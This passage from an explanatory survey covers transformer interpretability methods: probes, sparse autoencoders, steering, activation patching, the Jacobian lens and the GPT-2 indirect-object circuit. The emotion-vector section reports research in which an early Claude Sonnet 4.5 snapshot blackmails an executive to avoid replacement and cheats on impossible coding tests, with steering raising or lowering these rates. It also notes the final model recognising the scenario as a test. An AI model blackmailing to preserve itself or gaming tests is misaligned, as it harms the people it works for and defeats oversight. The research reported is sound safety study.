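# Concept-level, circuit-level and belief-state interpretability of transformer models

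## Background: representation and computation in a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It predicts what comes next in a text by performing billions of arithmetic operations, using numbers set by training rather than by engineers. Interpretability researchers study what the numbers inside the model represent as it processes a text, and how the model's parts turn those numbers into a prediction. Answering one of these questions often leaves the other open, even when the model is only adding two small numbers.

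### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In its basic training, it learns to give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the tokens so far. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The model writes text by picking a token from this distribution, appending it and repeating the process.

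The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the vector at each position. A final matrix converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. An activation is the vector that the model holds at a given layer and token position. Unlike activations, the weights are numbers set during training that stay the same from one text to the next.

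The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each part adds its output to the stream. With h for the stream, and leaving out some rescaling, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives the update in two steps:

h′ = h + attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Since the parts only add to the stream, its value at any layer is the original token vector plus everything earlier parts have written. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that all layers use but that does no processing itself. An attention head in layer 3 can write information that an MLP in layer 20 reads, unless something in between erases it. The stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning,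 because rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it would give exactly the same predictions. Researchers therefore mostly look for directions in the stream rather than studying single coordinates.

The MLP handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, usually producing a vector about four times as wide, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in it. It then multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the width of the residual stream. The numbers in the wider vector are the MLP's neurons.

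Attention is the part that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues showed that the work of each head splits cleanly in two. The query-key part compares the current position with each position up to and including it, and so determines where to look. The output-value part determines what to copy from there. For a head at position t, with x(s) for the vector at position s, the output is a weighted sum:

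output(t) = Σ A(t,s) · W_OV · x(s), over all positions s ≤ t

The weights A(t,s) come from the query-key part of the head. They are positive and add up to one. Each head also has its own output-value matrix, W_OV, which is the same for every position, so two heads can attend to the same token and copy different things from it. In the prompt "6 + 8 =", some heads must copy information about the two numbers to the equals sign, because the model produces the answer there. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found such heads in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, mostly in layers 9 to 14 of 28.

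### Features and the tools for finding them

The word "feature" usually means a direction in activation space, or a unit of a learned dictionary, that represents one property of the input. The further an activation extends along the direction, the more strongly the property is present. In the classic example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Toy Models of Superposition* but acknowledge that a satisfactory definition of a feature is hard to find. They consider three definitions and commit only loosely to one. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour. Some properties need more than one direction. For example, the days of the week lie on a circle, so representing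 them takes two directions.

A space with 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition means using these extra directions to store more features than there are dimensions. In one of the 2022 experiments, a tiny network was trained to represent five features in two dimensions. It stored only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but when each was rarely active, it stored more of them at oblique angles, with some interference between them. Superposition would explain why a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, though Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large models.

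If features overlap in this way, researchers need a way to separate them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Training penalises it for reproducing the activation inaccurately and for using many features at once. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied an SAE to a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons, and its analysis centred on a dictionary of 4,096 features. These included features for Arabic text and for DNA sequences, according to the review *Opening the Black Box of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024).

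Unlike an SAE, a linear probe is trained to find a quantity the researcher has chosen in advance. The researcher collects activations, labels each one with that quantity, and trains a simple linear model to predict the label. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the example of parts of speech: for "The cat meows for dinner", the probe should output determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. A high score on new sentences means that the activations contain the information. To find out whether the rest of the model uses it, researchers have to intervene.

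Steering, the simplest intervention, means adding a vector to a model's activations and observing how its behavior changes. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2024 that found a direction for refusal in the residual stream. Pushing the activations along this direction makes a chat model more likely to refuse a request, and pushing them the opposite way makes it more likely to comply. They add that the model may also encode refusal in other ways.

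Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input. For example, a researcher runs the model on "6 + 8 =" and saves the activation at the "6" in some layer, then runs the model on "3 + 8 =" and replaces the activation at the "3" in the same layer with the saved one. If the logit for 14 rises, the saved activation carried information about the first number that later layers use. Repeating the swap across layers and positions shows where the information travels. Researchers use these results to find circuits, sets of heads, neurons or features and the connections between them that carry out a particular computation.

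### One sum, several procedures

The school method for computing 47 + 35 is to add 7 and 5, write down 2, carry 1, and then add 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8. Another method uses a dial and needs no carrying. On a dial with ten marks, 47 is at 7, and adding 35 is equivalent to moving five marks, which ends at 2, the last digit of the answer. On a dial with 100 marks, starting at 47 and moving 35 marks gives the full answer, 82.

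Kantamneni and Tegmark found dials of this kind in GPT-J and two other open models of similar size, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They could describe the activation at a number a as a linear function of

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

That is one straight line plus four circles, which they call a generalised helix. To test this description, they patched the fitted helix into GPT-J in place of the real activation. In the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.2 on average, compared with 8.3 for the real activation and 3.1 for a polynomial fit. So the helix holds most of the information the model uses about the number.

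How the models add two helices is more contested. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J uses the dial method, known in the literature as the Clock algorithm. In their account, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine the helices of the two numbers into a helix for the sum, and later layers use that helix to produce the answer. But *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists several rival accounts of arithmetic in language models. In one, many neurons each apply a rule of thumb, without a single overall algorithm. Another has two pathways, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its exact digits.

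Small networks make it easier to see the difference between how a model stores information and how it computes with it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, so that the count returns to 0 after 58. The networks placed the numbers on circles, which can be used for addition in at least two ways. The Clock method adds the two angles, which requires multiplying the inputs, since cos(α+β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. The Pizza method averages the two points and checks which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. It can work without this multiplication, but the further apart the two points lie on the circle, the closer the midpoint comes to the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. The score, or logit, for the right answer should therefore shrink in proportion to |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, where a and b are the inputs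 and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The researchers isolated one circle at a time in a network with constant attention weights, and found that the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula for about 75%.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Clock and Pizza networks learn the same algorithm. They grouped the neurons in the trained networks published by Zhong and colleagues by frequency, and found nearly identical discs in both. If they are right, the Clock and the Pizza are still two valid ways to use one circle, but training did not produce the contrast that Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023.

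A clearer example comes from a large model, Llama-3.1-8B, which represents the months on a circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the model answers "six months after August" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 with the machinery it uses for ordinary sums, and only then converting 14 to February. When the researchers patched activations from month questions into plain addition prompts, the model produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases (counting some answers that were too large by exactly 100) and never produced a month. Someone who had seen only the circle would probably have guessed, wrongly, that the model moves six steps around it.

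It is harder to establish whether models use the carry from the school method. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained probes that could read the carries in additions of up to six digits from the activations of Olmo-3-7B, an open model. Dalton then patched in activations from problems with the opposite carry, but in 64 test pairs the model never gave the complete answer that the changed carry implied. The patches may have gone to the wrong place, or the model may not add by carrying at all; the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Training may also matter, since *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model that builds an explicit carry after being trained on multiplication in a suitable format.

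### Levels of explanation

The distinction between what a system represents and how it computes is older than transformers. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) described three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. Computational theory covers what the system computes and for what purpose. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the system encodes its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other. Implementation is the physical machinery. The university course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis* apply these levels to a cash register. The theory is addition, with rules such as commutativity. The algorithm adds the lowest digits first and carries when a sum exceeds 9. The implementation is wires and transistors, though an abacus can do the same addition without them.

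Marr's scheme gives trivial answers when applied directly to a trained network. Davies and Khakzar point out that one can always call the activations the representation and the network's whole calculation the algorithm, and learn nothing. They therefore divide Marr's middle level into semantic interpretation, which identifies the properties the model has learned to represent, and algorithmic interpretation, which identifies the operations it performs on those representations. In the addition example, the helix is a semantic finding and the Clock is an algorithmic claim.

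Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide interpretability methods differently, by where the search starts. Reverse engineering takes the network apart, proposes a role for each component and tests the proposal. Concept-based interpretability starts with a list of human concepts and looks for components that match them. One reason they give for reverse engineering is that a model may rely on concepts that nobody would think to list. The two divisions only partly overlap. For example, Davies and Khakzar count SAEs as semantic interpretation because SAEs produce representations, while Sharkey and colleagues count them as reverse engineering because no one supplies the concepts in advance.

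Interpretability work on transformers now has three starting points. Concept-level interpretability starts with a quantity people can name, such as truth or sentiment, and finds where and how the activations encode it. Circuit-level interpretability starts with something the model does and identifies the heads, neurons or features, and the connections between them, that carry it out. The belief-state approach starts with the theory of prediction, which implies that a good predictor must keep track of a probability distribution over the hidden states of the process that produces the text. It then looks for that distribution in the activations.

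## The case for starting from concepts

The basic unit of concept-level interpretability is a pattern of activity across many neurons that encodes something people can name. Single neurons often respond to too many different things to have a clear meaning, but a direction in the space of neuron activity can still have one.

The forum post *SAE vs. RepE* quotes another argument, from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove whole layers, so Hendrycks concludes that individual components offer less insight than the organisation between them. The experiments only partly support this conclusion, because a model may keep working without a layer if other layers can do the same job, and in that case there is still a mechanism to find.

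Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a better reason in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. In the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the word "sport" comes after "Jordan", so at "Jordan" the model retrieves whatever it has stored about the player, including "basketball" and "Chicago". Many later parts of the model might need "basketball", and many other names should lead to it. Having all these parts write and read the same direction is efficient, much as it is for programmers to agree on an interface. Nanda expects exceptions, because a concept that only one circuit writes and only one circuit reads needs no shared direction. If he is right, researchers should find stable directions for widely used concepts, but less reliably for others.

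### From a concept to a direction

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model encodes the sentiment of a film review. The researcher collects positive and negative reviews that differ as little as possible in anything but sentiment. If the positive reviews are also longer, a direction that separates the two sets may encode length. The researcher then runs the model on every review and saves the activation h at one layer and one position, often the last token, because the model has processed the whole text at that point.

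One way to get a direction from these activations is to fit a linear probe, usually a logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the review is positive, and training adjusts the vector w and the number b until p fits the labels. For more than two labels the probe becomes softmax(W · h), the form in a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. A difference of means needs no training at all:

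v = (mean of h over positive reviews) − (mean of h over negative reviews)

The probe is fitted to whatever best separates the labels, which can include accidental correlations. The difference of means points from the average negative review to the average positive one, so it also includes any other average difference between the two sets.

Researchers then test the probe on reviews held back from the original set, to see whether it has merely memorised its examples. Reviews from another website are a harder test, because quirks of the original set are unlikely to recur there.

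Steering along the direction is then a single addition:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes towards the opposite sentiment. To remove the concept instead, one subtracts the part of h that lies along v:

h ← h − ((v · h) / (v · v)) v

If steering makes the model continue a neutral review with praise, the direction affects the output and does not merely correlate with the input. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe how researchers use probe scores to rank candidate places in the model, then intervene to find out which ones matter.

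### Othello and representation engineering

The best-known early success is *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in games of Othello. Its training data contained only lists of moves, with no board or rules, yet it learned to choose legal moves almost without error. The researchers then trained probes on the model's activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong, but small nonlinear networks got only about 2% wrong. When the researchers edited the activations to flip a disc, the model's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for positions that no legal game could reach.

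The linear probes had failed because of how the squares were labelled. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players in turn, so whether a disc belongs to the player about to move matters more than its colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each square as the current player's, the opponent's or empty. Linear probes then recovered the board state almost perfectly, and adding a probe's direction to the residual stream changed the board state on which the model based its predictions.

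In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) turned this kind of work into a programme for language models. They borrowed a contrast from neuroscience, where one tradition explains thought through individual neurons and their connections, and a second through patterns of activity in whole populations of neurons. Circuit analysis resembles the first approach, and they argued for the second. Their standard procedure gives a model pairs of prompts, such as one telling it to be honest and one telling it to be dishonest, and extracts the main direction along which the activations differ. They used these directions to monitor and steer properties like honesty and power-seeking. Hendrycks, a co-author, lists later uses in the passage quoted in *SAE vs. RepE*: making models forget dangerous knowledge, resist adversarial attacks and hold different values.

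### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues applied the recipe on a much larger scale to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion, twelve on each of 100 topics. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. To reduce confounds, they also removed the directions that accounted for half of the variation in activations on emotionally neutral text.

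A vector made this way might respond only to emotional words. To test this, the researchers wrote prompts whose emotional meaning depends on a single number. A user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous at the higher dose. Early layers showed no systematic difference between the two prompts. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was much more active for the overdose, even though the user said they felt great.

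The researchers also asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (r = 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low (r = −0.74). Steering with "blissful" on the tokens naming an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, while "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across the 35 emotions they steered with, the correlations measured without steering closely predicted the effects of steering (r = 0.85). That agreement is hard to explain if the vectors pick up only accidental features of the stories.

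The largest effects came in tests of misconduct. In one scenario, the model plays an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the residual stream vector's typical length raised the rate to 72%, while adding "calm" at the same strength reduced it to zero. The researchers used the early snapshot because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

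They found a similar pattern in programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As they raised the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%.

Other vectors behaved less predictably. Adding a little anger increased blackmail, but adding a lot reduced it, because the model then told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Both "happy" and "sad" lowered the rate, so the effect does not depend only on whether the mood is good or bad. Sofroniew and colleagues claim that these directions influence what the model does, but they do not claim that it feels anything. A strong push along a direction also does not prove how the model uses that direction without intervention.

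One of their negative results shows how a probe can mislead. They wanted to find a direction that represents a character's emotion even when the character hides it or talks about something else. They trained a probe to tell 15 emotions apart in several kinds of dialogue. On held-out dialogues, its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83% depending on the kind, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it over ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most contained little discernible emotion. The probe had probably learned peculiarities of the dialogues, which testing on the same type of data did not reveal.

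### The Jacobian lens

The emotion study began with a list of words its researchers had written, whereas Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, begins with the model's own vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the lens and also makes a broader claim about how models reason.

An older tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final matrix directly to an activation from a middle layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. That works fairly well near the end of the model and poorly further back, where the model holds information in a different form. The J-lens corrects for the difference. If one nudges the activation at layer ℓ and position t, the nudge travels through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vectors at t and at later positions. For very small nudges the shift is a linear function of the nudge, and the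 matrix that relates them is called the Jacobian. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts that resembled training text and over all the positions in them:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over prompts and positions with t′ ≥ t

To read an activation h from layer ℓ, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps, a rescaling and the final matrix W_U:

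lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h))

This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are the readout. The averaging is essential because, on a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes what an activation stands for with how the model is about to use it there. Over many prompts, the particular uses tend to cancel out, leaving the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Another method, the tuned lens, trains a linear map at each layer to match the model's final prediction. The Anthropic researchers found that it tends to show the answer early and miss the steps in between.

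The J-lens is most informative about the steps between prompt and answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each token has its own direction, a row of W_U · J_ℓ, so the researchers could swap the activation's components along "spider" and "ant", leaving the rest unchanged. The model then answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the answer matching the new intermediate concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

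However, the "ant" direction might work only because it happens to overlap with the direction for "6". To test this, the researchers swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animal took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model goes through the animal to reach the number.

They also tested whether one direction serves many purposes, as Nanda's argument for shared directions implies. Replacing "France" with "China" should change the capital, the language and the continent, and it changed all three. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap gave the expected answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words.

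The lens never reads more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, but that part has an outsized effect. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a direction for the unstated intermediate answer by averaging activations, without using the lens, then split it into a component the lens can read and a remainder. The readable component made up only 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped it from acting through the readable component. A direction found by averaging can therefore contain much that contributes little to its effect.

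The researchers call the readable part a workspace, after a neuroscience theory that the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. Some tasks do not depend on the workspace. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in it while the model processed a Spanish passage and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model's answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

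In roughly the first third of the layers, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Those layers might hold nothing the model could put into words, or the lens might fail there. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* supports the second explanation. Errors build up in computing a Jacobian backwards through the layers, and the R-lens reduces them by treating certain nonlinear factors as constants. In "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens reads "Japan" from the token "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens first does so at layer 14. In nearly all the models compared, removing the R-lens direction for an intermediate concept reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction did. Readouts did not improve on the smallest models and improved most on the largest.

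In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described a further refinement, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. The original lens gives every position in the sample text equal weight, although some contribute mainly noise. The new version sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mainly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. It also adopts the R-lens's backward pass and filters out spurious tokens. The result is still one matrix per layer, and in their evaluations it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

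Outside tests of the original lens have given mixed results. Nanda's review reports a successful replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the logit lens did better than the original lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of the 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. Fitting the original lens on more data did not change the result. Model size may explain the difference. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the Anthropic team worked mainly with large production models and left open whether small ones have a workspace.

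### Plain probes and SAE features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could also let researchers avoid choosing concepts in advance. If an SAE's features match the concepts a model uses, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less likely to learn spurious correlations in the training data than a plain probe, which can use the whole activation. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this idea on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B IT, an open chat model.

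They trained probes on 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick the model into complying. Some of the harmless ones contained a harmful text but asked only for something innocent, such as a word count. For the final test, they used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with kinds of jailbreaks and innocent requests that were not in the training set. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

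The plain probe scored 1.0 on the training data, 1.0 on held-out prompts of the same type and 0.999 on new kinds of prompt. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features fitted it and did well on similar prompts but clearly worse on the new kinds, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information. When the researchers trained a plain probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, its score on the new kinds of prompt fell by 0.04 to 0.05.

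*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) broadened the comparison to 113 datasets. It tested whether adding SAE probes to the standard probing methods improves results when the best method for each dataset is chosen on validation data. SAE probes were chosen for 14 datasets, but average test performance fell slightly. Results were no better with few examples or unbalanced classes. In direct comparisons, an SAE probe also failed to beat logistic regression when the labels were noisy or the test data came from a different distribution.

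SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the SAE features that best separated their two original datasets responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They cleaned the data before training the probes, which partly explains the plain probe's near-perfect score. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an SAE, by looking at the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary probe. Smith and colleagues also report that an Anthropic team looking for biology-related misuse found a slight advantage for SAE probes when it took each feature's highest value across the whole prompt.

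Work from early 2026 qualifies the comparison but doesn't overturn it. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), an SAE probe for sycophancy in Gemma 2 models was less accurate than a plain probe but easier to interpret, because nearly all its weight was on a few features. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) argues for steering with SAE features, but the researchers deliberately ignored the features' descriptions when choosing them and found individual features hard to interpret as explanations.

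*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the most awkward finding for SAEs. Even with core parts of an SAE fixed at random values, probes on its features still did well, as did attempts to edit single facts through them. An SAE has tens of thousands of features, so some will match almost any concept by chance. A high probe score is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found the model's own concepts.

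### Whose vocabulary?

One objection to concept-level work is that the researcher chooses which concepts to look for. In Othello-GPT, linear probes for black and white pieces failed, which could have been taken as evidence that the model does not store the board linearly. But linear probes succeeded on the same kind of network when the labels were changed to the current player's pieces and the opponent's. A failed probe may therefore only mean that the researcher chose the wrong labels. Similarly, a list of 171 emotion words cannot identify a state that has no name in English.

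The J-lens partly addresses this, because words such as "fake" and "fictional" can appear in the readout without anyone guessing in advance that the model is treating a scenario as a test. But the lens can only show tokens from the model's fixed vocabulary. A concept such as prompt injection shows up as two separate words, and a concept with no close match among the tokens may not show up at all. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the three are related. Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and falsely detect others, and recommends it mainly as a source of hypotheses.

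The other half of the objection is that a readout does not show how the model computed the value. Nanda agrees, and classes the J-lens with methods that find a model's variables rather than its algorithms. The Anthropic team has no explanation of how a concept enters the workspace.

Defenders can reply that the order in which variables appear is evidence about the algorithm. When Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21 first, then 42 several layers later, and 49 only near the end. Activation patching confirmed that each value matters at the depth where it appears. This is good evidence that the model solves the problem in stages, but it doesn't show how the model gets from 4 and 17 to 21. The model could represent the numbers as angles and add them by rotation, combine many heuristics, or carry digits, and the lens would show the same 21 in each case.

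## The case for starting from circuits

Circuit-level interpretability starts with the parts of a model that do the calculation. Researchers have to examine these parts to find out, for example, how a model adds 4 and 17. Supporters of this approach hold that people understand a behaviour only when they can identify the parts of the model that produce it and show by experiment that those parts work together as described. Such an explanation should also predict behaviour nobody has observed yet, including which unusual inputs will cause the model to make mistakes.

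### What makes a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gave this approach its best-known worked example and a set of tests. The paper treats a model as a graph, where the nodes are terms in the model's calculation, such as the output of an attention head at one token, and the edges are the routes by which one term affects another. A circuit is the part of the graph responsible for a particular behaviour. Some researchers use a finer graph, with features as nodes instead of whole heads.

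Researchers test what a circuit can do alone by switching off the rest of the model. Setting the other outputs to zero is crude, because later layers may rely on a head's usual output. Wang and colleagues instead replaced each output with its average over a set of reference sentences. The average keeps only what those sentences share, so a head that normally passes on "Mary" now passes on something closer to "a name".

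Write F(M) for the whole model's average score on a task, and F(C) for the score of the circuit with the rest switched off. The circuit is faithful if the two are close:

|F(M) − F(C)| is small

Now suppose the model contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the job. A researcher who finds one of them has a faithful circuit but has missed half the mechanism. The test of completeness catches this by removing the same nodes K from both the circuit and the model:

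|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small, for every set K of nodes in C

If K is the whole circuit the researcher found, removing it leaves nothing of C, while M still works because of the spare copy. The gap is large, so the circuit correctly fails the test.

Minimality guards against padding. For each node v in the circuit, there must be some set K of other nodes whose removal makes v matter:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, for some K

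Removing K first is necessary because a part with a working backup looks useless.

In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) objects that people who talk about circuits assume an answer to the hardest question, which is how to tell where one circuit ends and another begins. The essay tentatively suggests looking for parts that training keeps or discards together. Wang and colleagues could avoid the question because they chose one narrow task and used it to define the circuit's boundary.

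### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

GPT-2 small is a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule for getting the answer is to find the names so far, drop any that appears twice and output the one that is left. Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The gap between the two names' logits, used as the score F in the tests, averaged 3.56.

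Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, a refinement of activation patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for everything that comes after it, whereas path patching changes it only for chosen targets, such as the final logits or one later head. This separates the head's direct influence from its indirect influence. They took the replacement activations from a version of the same sentence with three unrelated names, which has no single right answer.

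They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. At "went", the token after the first "John", Previous Token Heads record that "John" came just before. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first one and write its position into the residual stream. Induction Heads serve the same function, but use the record at "went" to locate the earlier "John".

The remaining groups work at the final "to", where the model produces the answer. S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and signal to the Name Mover Heads which name and which position to avoid. These signals enter the Name Movers' queries, so these heads attend mainly to "Mary", and they copy whatever name they attend to into the output. Negative Name Movers instead lower the score of the name they attend to, which the researchers guess may limit the model's loss when it is wrong. Backup Name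 Movers are mostly inactive until something disables the regular ones.

Separate evidence supports each role. To check that Name Movers copy names, the researchers fed names through these heads' output-value matrices. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. To check what the earlier heads send, they patched in outputs from sentences where the first "John" was in a different position. This lowered the score by at least 88% as much as the same change to the S-Inhibition Heads, whereas changing the name but not its position had little effect (under 8%). The earlier heads pass on a word's position rather than the word itself, which someone probing only for names could easily have missed.

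The circuit did well on faithfulness, reaching 87% of the full model's score on its own. It also passed minimality, though some heads contributed as little as 1% of the score. It did less well on completeness. The researchers had discovered the backups when they disabled all three Name Movers and the score fell by only 5%. With the backups included, removing random sets of heads or whole groups affected the circuit and the model about equally. But a search that picked nodes one at a time to widen the gap found sets for which the two differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original score, so the circuit still leaves out something the model uses for this task.

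"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a cruder circuit, without the Backup Name Movers or the Negative Name Movers. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, and only the completeness tests showed that it was incomplete. Faithfulness alone is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is correct, and for some behaviours quite different circuits fit equally well.

A better argument for the circuit is that the researchers used it to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. The researchers inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the story, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John a third time instead lowered the rate to 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the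 circuit.

The explanation also leaves out the MLPs. The model could still do the task when any single MLP after the first layer was removed, but not when all of them were. In GPT-2 medium, the next size up, some of the heads that directly affect the answer do not attend to either name, so the explanation may not hold for that model. Researchers still use the original task to test new methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looked for features that mark the prompts GPT-2 small gets wrong, which were about a fifth of its sample. Wang and colleagues found a much lower error rate when they compared only the two names.

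### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* published two papers on tracing what a model does with a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. The nodes in the circuits are now mostly features, and the analysis includes the MLPs.

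The researchers first train a transcoder, which is like an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which does roughly what the original does but has parts that are easier for people to interpret. The replacement model for Haiku had 30 million features.

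"Roughly" is not good enough for explaining a particular answer, so they correct the replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and position, they take the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version, and add it back as a fixed error term. They also hold the attention patterns at the values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, plus a constant. That makes the edges of the graph easy to calculate:

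edge from s to t = activation of s × strength of the connection from s to t

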